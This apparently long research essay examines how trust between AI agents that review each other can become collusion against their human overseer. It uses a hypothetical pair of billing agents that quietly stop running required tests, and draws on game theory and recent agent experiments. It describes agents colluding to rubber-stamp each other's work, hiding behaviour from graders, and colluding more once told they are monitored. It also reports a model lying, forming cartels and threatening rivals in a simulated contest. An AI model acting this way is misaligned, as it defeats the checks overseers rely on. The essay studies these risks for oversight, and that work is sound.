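# When Trust Between AI Agents Turns into Collusion Against Human Oversight

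## How trust between AI agents can work against the people overseeing them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, using tools, memory or messages to get a task done. Companies increasingly put several agents on one job, and each agent has to decide how much of the others' work to check. Checking takes time and computing power, so agents that can rely on each other get more done. But the people responsible for the job often depend on those checks too, and may not notice when the checks stop.

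Suppose two agents, A and B, maintain the billing software of a small company. The engineer overseeing them requires that neither agent release a change until the other has run the tests and attached the results. B misses a fault in one of A's changes, and the change charges some customers twice. B then starts rechecking every line A writes. A reports the cause, adds a test that would have caught the fault, and delivers thirty changes in a row without another one. B's checks get shorter and then stop. A, whose work now goes through without questions, stops checking B's. By the end of the month, each agent approves the other's changes within seconds and attaches no test results, but the engineer's log still shows a second agent's approval on every change.

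Getting over a mistake helps A and B as co-workers, because a team that never did so would keep rechecking old work. But each agent was also supposed to review the other for the engineer, and both have stopped.

Those two jobs call for different amounts of trust. When B builds on A's code without rereading it, B's own work breaks if the code is bad, so B has some chance of finding out. A monitor is an AI model that judges another AI's work or conduct and reports to the overseer, the person or organisation that the agents answer to (here, the engineer). The monitor's verdict is useful to the overseer because it could be favourable or unfavourable. If the monitor approves because A has a good reputation, the overseer gets A's opinion of its own work, presented as the monitor's.

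### Trust, warrant and independence

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from a sociological definition of trust between people, in which one party trusts another if it believes the other will act in its interest and accepts being vulnerable to what the other does. Trust therefore exists only where something can go wrong. The paper adds that trust always concerns a "contract", a specific thing that one party relies on the other to do in a particular context. The paper is about people who use AI, but the idea also applies to trust between AI agents. Agent B may have good reason to rely on agent A for correct date arithmetic but none to rely on A's word that the tests passed.

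An agent's beliefs are hard to observe, so researchers mostly judge agents by their behavior. Here, trust between agents means one agent's willingness to rely on another's work without paying to check it. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this by how many paid checks an agent gave up once it knew its partner's record.

Trust in another agent is warranted when it matches how reliable that agent has proved under actual checks. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) quantifies a closely related idea, calibrated reliance. Each scenario specifies how likely a partner is to fail, the cost of a check and the cost of a failure. The best action (rely, check, help or take over) is the one with the lowest expected total cost over the rest of the job. In one scenario, testing a junior source costs 0.30 but lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven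 AI models chose to test. The number of checks alone doesn't show whether trust is warranted, because an agent can also check too little. Even a partner that is nearly always right should be checked when an error would be ruinous.

In the billing software example, how much checking is worthwhile depends on whose interests are counted. A double charge hurts the company and its customers, but it matters to A and B only as far as their instructions or training make it matter. The agents' trust in each other could be well calibrated to their own interests, and they could still check far less than the engineer would want.

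The evidence behind restored trust, meaning trust that returns after a failure, breach or conflict has reduced it, also becomes outdated. B had fair reason to trust A again after the thirty clean changes, because B checked most of them. Later approvals add nothing to A's record, however good the log looks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an agent can manipulate the trust that others build up from its past behaviour.

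Through oversight, responsible people see, judge and correct what AI systems do. Oversight relies on agents like B because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents act faster than people can review, and people flooded with approval requests start to rubber-stamp them. The engineer needed an independent verdict from B, one that did not depend on A's favour, A's messages, the pair's shared history or errors the two have in common. Reid and colleagues call the loss of this independence "evaluator false consensus". Their definition covers both an AI evaluator that defers to the agents it evaluates and one that makes the same mistakes as they do.

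Unverified acceptance, which means approving another agent's work without the evidence the rules require, can do harm even when no agent is scheming. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, trusting each other over the people who repeatedly told them it did not exist. No agent stood to gain, so "collusion" would be an odd word for this.

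### How risk analyses since 2024 have described collusion

Collusion is cooperation between agents that undermines a rule or interest of the overseer, or of others outside the group. The word comes from markets and public contracts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes collusion in those settings as several parties breaking the rules together to gain at other people's expense.

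In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They defined collusion as agents coordinating in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, the agents also communicate through hidden channels that look innocent. A and B would not qualify as secret colluders, because the engineer can read their approvals in a log.

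Motwani and colleagues also argued that secret collusion requires no intent to deceive. If agents do better on their main goal by colluding and are penalized only if caught, secret collusion scores higher than both honest work and open collusion. A badly specified objective could therefore be enough to produce it.

A year later the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which classifies failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals overlap. Several later analyses build on this classification.

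Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, which differ on which side drivers should move to for emergency vehicles. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Overfishing is a standard example. In simulated resource problems that the report cites, even the most advanced models sustained the shared resource only 54% of the time.

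Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want.

The billing agents don't fit this scheme neatly. The report introduces collusion as a problem of competitive settings such as markets, but A and B are colleagues. Its fuller definition does cover them, since it includes agents with compatible interests that cooperate in an unwelcome way. *Colosseum* (2026) studies this neglected case, looking for collusion inside teams that are supposed to cooperate. Reid and colleagues reserve "algorithmic collusion" for agents that belong to different organisations, and under a single owner they speak of false consensus and similar failures. The same pair of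 agents could therefore count as colluding in one framework and not in another. The broad definition is more useful for oversight, because the engineer loses the check whichever term applies.

Collusion outside markets also matters because many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe set one model to watch, test or argue against another, and they depend on the two not cooperating. Some researchers have argued that designers can easily prevent such collusion by restricting the models' channels, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues replied in 2025 that very few studies had checked how well the proposals hold up.

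### Too little trust, and the price of creating more

Hammond and colleagues, under the heading "commitment and trust", worry mostly that agents will trust each other too little. Agents that cannot count on each other to carry out their part of a plan pass up deals that would benefit everyone, and in high-stakes situations the mistrust can end in conflict. The usual remedy is a credible commitment, in which an agent makes it impossible for itself to back out, or ensures that it would lose a lot by doing so, and the others believe that it will follow through.

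An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, which makes extortion easier. Commitments can also be too rigid, or mistaken from the start. The report's examples include an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

Hammond and colleagues suggest several remedies, including limits on what agents may commit to, ways to renegotiate, lasting identities so that agents can earn reputations, and monitoring that protects privacy. They also suggest letting agents read or simulate each other's code to predict what they will do.

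Most of these mechanisms build trust between agents, but none of them determines what that trust is used for. If A and B could bind themselves to approve each other's work, their promise would be credible, but it would work against the engineer. Similarly, a reputation system could record that B is agreeable to work with, when the engineer needs to know how often B catches faults.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay the Cooperative AI Foundation published in August 2026, Anderson argues that training that reduces one of the three failures can make another more likely. Developers already train agents to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent. That should reduce miscoordination, but it also rewards deference, and an agent that readily drops its own task for the group's is easier to draw into collusion. Tight limits on message length add to the problem by favouring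 shorthand that people may find hard to read.

According to Anderson, other kinds of training cause their own problems. Rewarding each agent for its share of a joint result encourages agents to free-ride, claim credit falsely and obscure their work so that others cannot copy it. Training agents to compete, or to resist exploitation by hostile agents, may make them aggressive and so attached to their current goal that people find them harder to correct.

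The essay's best evidence concerns competition. In a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena, Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both for a later model. This is close to a controlled test, though Anthropic changed two things at once. The case is also hard to classify as competition alone, since training for competition produced cartels, which are a form of collusion.

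The case against cooperative training is weaker so far. It rests largely on OpenAI's belief that subordinate training helped make its agents defer to one another in the attack on the company Hugging Face. Anderson concedes that many details of that incident remain unclear. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much cooperative training increases collusion.

Anderson also doubts that developers can fix this by adding an AI grader to penalise bad behaviour. As long as the behaviour earns a high reward, training will favour subtler versions of it, and agents may collude to hide it from the grader.

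### Four explanations for the same approval

Suppose the engineer finally opens the log and sees that B approved one of A's changes within seconds. That change fails to bill customers who signed up on 29 February. At least four different sequences of events could have led to that approval.

| Explanation | What happened before B approved | If a newcomer took B's place |
|---|---|---|
| Useful coordination | The engineer had allowed the agents to share one test run for small changes. B examined A's run and found it in order. The tests did not cover 29 February. | The newcomer would approve too. |
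| Explicit collusion | B had offered to skip the tests on A's changes if A did the same, and A had agreed. | The newcomer, having made no such deal, would run the tests. |
| Tacit collusion | They exchanged no offer. Whenever B objected to something, A held up B's next change for hours. When B approved, so did A. Both came to approve everything. | The newcomer would run the tests, at least at first. |
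| Correlated error | B ran the tests and read the code. A and B are copies of one model, and both overlooked 29 February. | Another copy would probably miss it. A different model might not. |

Explicit collusion leaves the clearest evidence because the agents exchange messages, while tacit collusion shows only in the pattern of their approvals. Hammond and colleagues caution that the two may be hard to tell apart in AI agents, whose choices can become linked through a common cause, such as the same training, as well as through communication.

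*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of language-model agents tacitly colluded on prices when they gave weight to future profit, but not when they were short-sighted. The paper does not claim to identify the reasoning behind this behavior. It argues that nobody can verify the reasoning of colluding executives either, so authorities judge them by their conduct, and people who oversee AI should do the same.

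Judging collusion by conduct works well for prices, which an investigator can compare with what a competitive market would charge. It works less well for approvals, because a wrong approval looks the same whether it came from a deal between the agents or from a blind spot. The conduct examined therefore has to include whether the approving agent ran the tests.

Similar models often make or miss the same mistakes without any coordination, which is called correlated error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared a large number of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This happened about 60% of the time on one of the two leaderboards they used. The overlap was greater between related models and also between more accurate ones, so better models may not make better reviewers.

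Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, which should help but may not be enough. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested one OpenAI model and three Anthropic models on 46 hard science questions. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. When models from the two companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to be highly confident. The sample is small and at least one comparison was not statistically significant, so the results support caution about agreement between companies' models more than they support any particular number.

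The hardest distinction to draw is between useful coordination and tacit collusion. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and warn that penalizing all coordination would also deter agents from the kind people want. In the billing example, the boundary depends on the engineer's rule. Sharing a test run is good teamwork if the rule allows it, but a breach if the rule requires a fresh run. If the engineer never wrote down what evidence an approval needs, even a complete record of what A and B did would not show which it was.

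## What game theory and the economics of supervision predict

Economists studied arrangements like A and B's long before AI agents existed. The theory of repeated games explains how two parties can keep cooperating without a binding contract. Models of supervision explain when someone employed to watch another has a reason to overlook misconduct. Both assume that the parties weigh gains against losses, so their predictions apply to AI agents only as far as training and instructions make them do so.

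### Why the condition for lasting cooperation leaves outsiders out

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each gets R (the reward) if both cooperate, and a lower payoff, P (the punishment), if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation), the highest payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the lowest. In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

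"Cooperating" here means cooperating only with the other player. For A and B, it could mean approving the other's change without running the tests, and defecting would then mean running them and reporting every fault. Suppose the engineer gives an agent credit for each fault it reports and delays the work of the agent that made it. B then does best when A approves B's changes without testing them and B reports A's faults. Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

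If the game has no fixed end, concern for later rounds can hold the pair together. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Under grim punishment, the harshest strategy, each player cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects forever. A player that keeps cooperating gets R every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

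R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the billing payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

This condition does not include the engineer's gains and losses. Suppose that in one case cooperation means untested approvals, which cost the company 10 each round, and in another it means cleaning up a shared test server after use, which saves the company 10 each round. If the agents' own payoffs are the same in both cases, so is the threshold. Anything that raises δ, such as a longer partnership, makes both kinds of cooperation easier to sustain. This fits the pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where agents colluded only when they gave weight to future profit.

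Even if the condition is met, A and B may not collude. Patient players can sustain many outcomes, including one in which both always check strictly, and the theory doesn't predict which one two particular agents will reach.

The engineer can still change the sums by catching the pair. Suppose that in each round there is a chance q that the engineer detects the collusion, after which both agents get P for good. Measured as the excess over P, colluding earns R − P for each round it lasts, and defecting earns T − P once. Colluding is worthwhile when

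(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ T − P, which simplifies to δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Collusion fails once the detection rate q exceeds 0.375 if the discount factor δ is 0.8, or about 0.167 if δ is 0.6. Even when δ is close to 1, meaning the two agents value the future almost as much as the present, collusion fails once q exceeds 0.5.

These are demanding rates. At a q of 0.375, the engineer would catch the pair within three rounds on average, yet colluding would still be just about worthwhile because detection only ends the arrangement. If there were also an immediate penalty of 4 points for each agent in a pair caught colluding, and an agent that had just defected was exempt, the threshold at a δ of 0.8 would fall from 0.375 to about 0.167.

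All of this assumes that agents respond to the risk of being caught. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment that tried to deter collusion by telling agents that their behaviour, their reasoning or both would be monitored. The warnings generally made collusion only slightly less severe. In one condition, an agent implicitly prompted to collude did so significantly more after it was told that its reasoning would be monitored, but the model that graded its reasoning did not rate that reasoning as more collusive. The result doesn't refute the theory, because a warning in a prompt is much weaker than a penalty experienced in training. But an overseer who only announces a detection rate shouldn't count on the deterrent effect the formula predicts.

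### What honest reporting has to pay

The detection rate also depends on someone checking the work and reporting what they find, and the engineer had given that job to B. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three levels. A principal wants to know how the work is going, an agent does the work, and a supervisor between them can sometimes get evidence about the agent. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot forge it. When the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent can offer the supervisor a favour in return for reporting that they found nothing. The paper's main theme is that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and communication.

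The principal can counter this by rewarding the supervisor for honest reporting at least as much as the agent's favour is worth to the supervisor. Suppose the agent would lose 100 if the evidence came out. It would give up to 100 to keep the evidence hidden, but the supervisor usually receives less than the agent gives. A secret payment may be discovered, a promise may be broken, and help may be worth less to the receiver than what the giver gives up. If the supervisor receives 60% of the value, the reward for reporting must be at least 60. Trust between the two reduces the loss because the supervisor has less reason to doubt that the agent will deliver. If trust raises the share to 90%, the principal must offer at least 90, which is 50% more, even though the agent's work is no better or worse than before.

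Much of the literature assumed some loss of this kind. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) offered some foundations for it, using a model in which an interest group captures a regulator through repeated dealings. In that model, the long-run outcome depends on how patient the parties are and what they know. So the share of a favour that survives depends partly on the relationship, and a pair with a long future together can be expected to lose less.

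*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) found that a firm may do better to promise a regulator a lucrative future job than to pay a hidden bribe, because the jobs are public and show regulators that the firm rewards leniency. An AI agent whose approval history shows that it goes easy on lenient reviewers would have a similar advantage, and it would not need to make an offer.

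In Tirole's model, a harsher penalty deters the agent from misbehaving, but it also makes the supervisor's silence worth more to an agent that has already misbehaved. If the agent stood to lose 200 and the supervisor received 90% of a favour's value, the reward for reporting would have to be 180 to match what the agent could offer.

B, however, stopped running tests, so it had no failed test to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, treat hiding results and not monitoring as different problems. In ex post collusion, the supervisor and the agent agree to misrepresent what supervision found. In ex ante collusion, the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. Bac and Kucuksenel added ex ante collusion and the cost of supervision to Tirole's model, and found that the principal can ignore ex ante collusion if supervision is likely to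 produce information cheaply.

A good track record weakens B's incentive to check A's work. Suppose a full test run costs B 5, and B earns 60 for each fault it reports. If one change in six contains a fault, a test run earns 10 on average, more than it costs. After thirty clean changes, B may estimate the chance of a fault at one in thirty. A test run then earns only 2 on average, so B does better to skip it, even if A offers nothing in return. To keep B checking, the engineer would have to pay at least 150 per fault, or pay for each test run regardless of what it finds.

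Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derived the same pattern for two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether an answer needs closer examination. The auditor gains c for catching a bad answer, pays a for every audit and loses f for a false alarm. Auditing pays only while the solver's chance of behaving well is below

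(c − a)/(c + f).

If c is 10, a is 1 and f is 2, the limit is 75%. Once the solver behaves well more often than that, the auditor does better to stop auditing, which gives the solver a reason to misbehave again. Stronger penalties for the solver can therefore reduce the amount of auditing.

Agarwal and colleagues had a separate program adjust the rewards during training because, under the conditions they consider typical, fixed rewards give the two models no stable point to settle at. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, the method reduced hallucinations on programming problems by as much as 52%. This is evidence that rewarding the auditor properly can help, though the two models were trained for a narrow task with answers that a computer can check.

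### What could count as a favour between AI systems

AI agents seldom have money to offer each other, but they can trade other things. The most obvious is approval, with each agent letting the other's changes through. An agent could also give a colleague a good rating in a reputation system, do part of its work, share credit for a joint result, or omit from a report information that would get the colleague corrected or replaced. Any of these is a favour in Tirole's sense only if it helps the receiver achieve something its training or instructions have led it to pursue, such as finishing tasks quickly.

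The analogy with people is weakest here. A human supervisor has wants that persist from job to job and don't have to be trained in. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" much more narrowly, to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In that sense, promising a trained model 90 points for an honest report would have no effect unless its training had taught it to respond to such promises. Favours that are repaid later also require memory. A human inspector can wait years for a job offer, but an agent that starts each task with no record of the last one cannot tell who owes it a favour unless shared logs or notes supply that history.

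Rewards are also cheaper for AI. A company that pays an inspector 90 has 90 less to spend, while a developer can set a reward of 90 in training at no extra cost. Tirole's condition therefore seems easy to meet, but a monitor that earns a lot for every accusation will learn to accuse too often, so false alarms need a penalty. In the example above, raising that penalty from 2 to 8 lowers the limit from 75% to 50%, and the auditor would stop checking a partner that behaves well only slightly more than half the time.

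Idowu and colleagues suggest using overseer agents that have no stake in the other agents' reward and are trained to detect suspicious coordination. In Tirole's terms, the agents being watched would have little to offer such an overseer. B, by contrast, needed A's approval for its own work. But removing the favours only addresses collusion. A monitor with no stake can still miss the 29 February fault if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code.

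### When restored trust keeps collusion going

Grim punishment describes A and B poorly, because they went back to working together after a double charge. Such forgiveness could in principle make collusion more or less stable, and economists have built models of both outcomes.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how temporary breakdowns can help a cartel survive. In their model, several firms hold back production to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price drops both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger price, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel.

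A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a costly breakdown more likely. In equilibrium the two effects balance, so no firm overproduces. Breakdowns still occur when demand is weak, even though the firms know that none of them is to blame. They go through with the breakdown because every firm would have a reason to overproduce if low prices had no consequences.

Green and Porter list four features an industry needs for their model to apply. It must be stable over time. Firms must be able to vary only their output, so they cannot single out a suspected cheat for punishment. All information except each firm's own production must be public. And the signal that firms watch must be an imperfect guide to what the others did. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s came close. In an illustration with weekly prices and numbers similar to Porter's estimates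 for the railways, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. In the model, these price wars hold the cartel together. The usual view had been that they showed a cartel falling apart, and some people had concluded from this that regulators could leave such industries alone.

The billing payoffs show the same effect on a small scale. Assume that δ is still 0.8 and that in one round out of ten an innocent failure looks like a betrayal. If A and B respond with two rounds of strict checking and then return to mutual approval, neither gains by defecting, and they collude in about five rounds out of six. A single round of strict checking would be too short to deter defection. Grim punishment would deter it, but the first false alarm would end the collusion permanently. An engineer who looked at the log during the strict rounds would probably think the review process was working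 well.

Green and Porter's firms all lose money during a breakdown, so if they could talk to each other, they would have reason to agree to skip it. Farrell and Maskin (1989) studied this problem in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. After one player cheats, both may prefer to overlook it and carry on. But a player who expects to be forgiven has little to fear from cheating, which removes the threat that kept the players cooperating. Farrell and Maskin therefore looked for plans that survive such talks. They call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players like less than some other situation the same plan could produce. Grim punishment fails this test because both players would rather go back to cooperating than defect forever.

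A punishment can survive renegotiation if the injured player benefits from it, as can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B defects and then has to do penance by cooperating for one round while A defects. A gets 5 in that round instead of 3, so it has no reason to let B off. B gained 2 by defecting but loses 3 in the next round, worth 2.4 at a δ of 0.8, so it ends up worse off. B also accepts the penance, because refusing would earn it only 1 point and delay the return to cooperation. Farrell and Maskin report a result by van Damme that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation at the same discount factors that would sustain it if renegotiation were impossible. A one-round penance is enough to show this for the payoffs they use, but not for every set of payoffs. With the billing payoffs, one round is enough only if δ is at least two-thirds.

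They stress that the prisoner's dilemma is unusual in this respect. When two firms compete by choosing quantities, patient firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. When they compete by choosing prices, each needs almost a third, because it is harder to hurt one firm while leaving the other better off. In a modified game of stone, paper, scissors, players who can renegotiate can do no better than they would by playing each round in isolation. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistaken step in the proof of the general sufficient conditions and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The billing example doesn't depend on that proof, since its sums can be checked directly.

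If renegotiation weakens collusion, obstacles to renegotiation could strengthen it. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, applied this idea to the Sherman Act, the American law that forbids firms to discuss prices in meetings. If the law makes meetings moderately costly, firms may still meet to set up a cartel but find it too costly to meet again to forgive a firm that cheated. The ban could then help them collude. Similarly, an overseer might strengthen collusion between agents by restricting their messages enough to stop them from repairing an agreement after it fails, but not enough to stop them from reaching one. This argument is theoretical and is not enough reason on its own to drop limits on communication.

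Experiments with people give another reason for caution. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had players send each other messages in a game where collusion could last if they all understood that cheating would be punished. Credible threats made before play helped collusion most, and promises to collude also helped. Contrary to some of the theory, collusion also became easier when players could renegotiate, apparently because they could punish a cheater effectively by scolding them. A player who has been cheated loses almost nothing by scolding, so they are less tempted to skip the punishment.

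The models disagree largely about what has to happen before trust returns. Green and Porter fix the length of the breakdown in advance and don't let the firms bargain it away, so the firms must go through all of it before they cooperate again. Farrell and Maskin let the players bargain after every round, so a punishment that hurts both of them is not believable. What the players can observe also matters. If they see each other's actions perfectly, as Farrell and Maskin assume, an honest failure never sets off a punishment. With only a noisy signal, a pair that never forgives will eventually punish an honest failure and end its cooperation for good.

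A and B can read the same log and message each other at any time, so they resemble Farrell and Maskin's players more than Green and Porter's railways. A pact to skip the tests should be fragile if the punishment for breaking it is strict checking that hurts both agents and that they can call off at once. The pact becomes much more stable if the agent that broke it has to make amends in a way that benefits the other, for example by approving the other's next few changes without reading them.

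## Experiments on how AI agents form, lose and restore trust

The theory of repeated games assumes that players relax when a partner behaves well, react when it cheats, and relax again once it makes amends. Language models may not behave this way. A few experiments, nearly all from 2026, have tested individual steps of the process.

### What a clean record is worth

Chen measured trust with a game in which four agents escape from a room if one of them submits the right four-part password. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

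In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password built from the team's answers. A correct password frees every surviving agent, but a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that escapes scores its remaining coins, and an agent that dies scores nothing.

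Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen could choose the games in which D's answer would be wrong. Nobody tells the other agents about D's mistakes, so they have to infer them when an agent checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or when a volunteer dies.

Some models check often, no matter who their partners are. To separate this habit from trust, Chen also ran each model without memory of earlier games, so that every partner was new to it. Trust is how many fewer checks a model makes than in this baseline once it can remember how its partners have done. In the runs with memory, D was either always right or failed on one of five schedules over eleven games: game 1 only; games 1 and 2; games 1 to 3; games 4 and 5; or games 1 and 5.

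| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Checks per game, D wrong in game 1 only | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
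| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When their partner was always right, the four more capable models cut their checking by about 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini checked somewhat less, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the drop is statistically significant.

Chen argues that these models were not simply saving coins, because a model doing that would save them regardless of D's record. The agents' reasoning supports this. One Opus agent justified not checking by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in earlier games.

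However, GPT-5.1's trust was mainly in its other two teammates, which were copies of itself, rather than in D. Even without memory, it directed only 7% of its checks at D, so nearly all the checks it dropped were on the copies. This did little harm with simple arithmetic. On harder work, copies tend to share blind spots, so an overseer would have less reason to welcome fewer checks.

### What happens after a failure

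When D failed in game 1, no trust had formed yet, so the failure mostly limited how much could form afterwards. Opus and GPT-5.1 ended up checking more than when they trusted their partners but less than with strangers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as if it had no history with its partners. Sonnet was an exception, making 2.19 checks per game after the early failure and 2.20 when D never failed.

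Only the schedule with failures in games 4 and 5 broke trust that had already formed. Opus's checks rose from 1.33 to 2.51 per game, and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87. These averages include the first three games, before the failures, so they probably understate the increase. Both models still checked much less than they would have checked strangers.

The models also differed in which agents they checked. After a single failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, but Opus and Sonnet spread theirs across the whole team, including agents that had made no mistake. Concentrated checks direct the effort to the agent that failed. When a model checks everyone, one unreliable agent slows the whole team, though the wider checks could also catch an error that the other agents share. The difference may be one of degree, because after two failures in a row at the start, both Claude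 models aimed more than half their checks at D.

Trust came back more slowly than it had formed. When a partner had a clean record, most of the drop in checking came within a few games. After a failure, checking declined gradually, and for most models it had not returned to its lowest level by game 11.

The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, but only 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests this is because the agents carry a short written summary from game to game, and two failures in a row are easy to summarise as "D is unreliable".

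Part of the gap may come from how Chen calculated the averages. When D failed in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games counted came before the second failure. The pattern is also weaker for failures midway through a run. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, less than when the failures were far apart, though three of the games counted came before D had failed at all.

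If the effect is real, an agent whose mistakes are spread out will keep more of its partners' trust than one that makes the same number close together. In the billing example, B would trust A more if A double-charged customers once in March and once in June than if it did so twice in one week, although the company would lose the same amount.

### Why constant checking lost

GPT-5.1, which formed trust readily, had the best score on every schedule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst by a wide margin. In the runs where D failed at least once, Flash made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1 but volunteered a password half as often. About 44% of its agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Of the Flash agents that died, 99% died because nobody had volunteered.

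Flash's caution did protect it from the danger that checking is meant to prevent. Chen's figures imply that about 0.6% of Flash agents died from submitting a wrong password, compared with about 5% of GPT-5.1 agents. Flash lost because delay was very dangerous under these rules. If delay had carried little risk and a wrong password had killed the whole team, the ranking might have been different. Flash may also have been indecisive for reasons unrelated to trust, as it was one of the two smaller models.

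Between these extremes, the best approach depended on how reliable D was. When D was always right, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins per agent per game, nearly matching GPT-5.1, but it scored only about 1.9 when D failed in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5. Sonnet scored 3.08 when D was always right and about 2.7 on both failure schedules.

Chen acknowledges several limits. The puzzles were one- and two-digit arithmetic, and D could not react to being suspected. There were only ten runs for each failure schedule and five with a D that was always right. The biggest gap for oversight is that the game had no overseer. An agent that trusted a wrong answer risked its own life, so its checks protected the agent and its team. The results therefore can't show whether a model would keep making checks that only someone else needed.

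Chen also did not calculate how much checking would have been best. Chu and Huang did this for their 324 scenarios, each with three decisions, and tested seven mostly newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three decisions in 314 scenarios (97%). The other six models did so in 57 to 82%.

Agents found it easier to respond to evidence than to respond by the right amount. In one scenario, a plain contract was best after a partner had succeeded, and a contract that paid for performance was best after it had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after success and a full guarantee after failure. They were right to choose more protection after failure, but they paid for too much in both cases.

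Sonnet 5 also bought a test in 29 of 32 cases where no test was worth its price. In 15 cases, dividing the work differently would have shown which partner was reliable and been worth the small extra cost, but Sonnet 5 did this only once. Seven of these cases had a counterpart in which the models could buy similar information as an audit, and Sonnet 5 bought the audit every time. It seems to have treated checking as a separate, labelled action and missed evidence it could have gathered while working.

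Better information about partners helped only slightly. When Chu and Huang gave GPT-6 Luna the exact probabilities that its partners were reliable, it corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Sol's results suggest that more capable models may largely overcome such problems, at least when the costs are stated explicitly and count against the agent itself.

### Apologies with and without compensation

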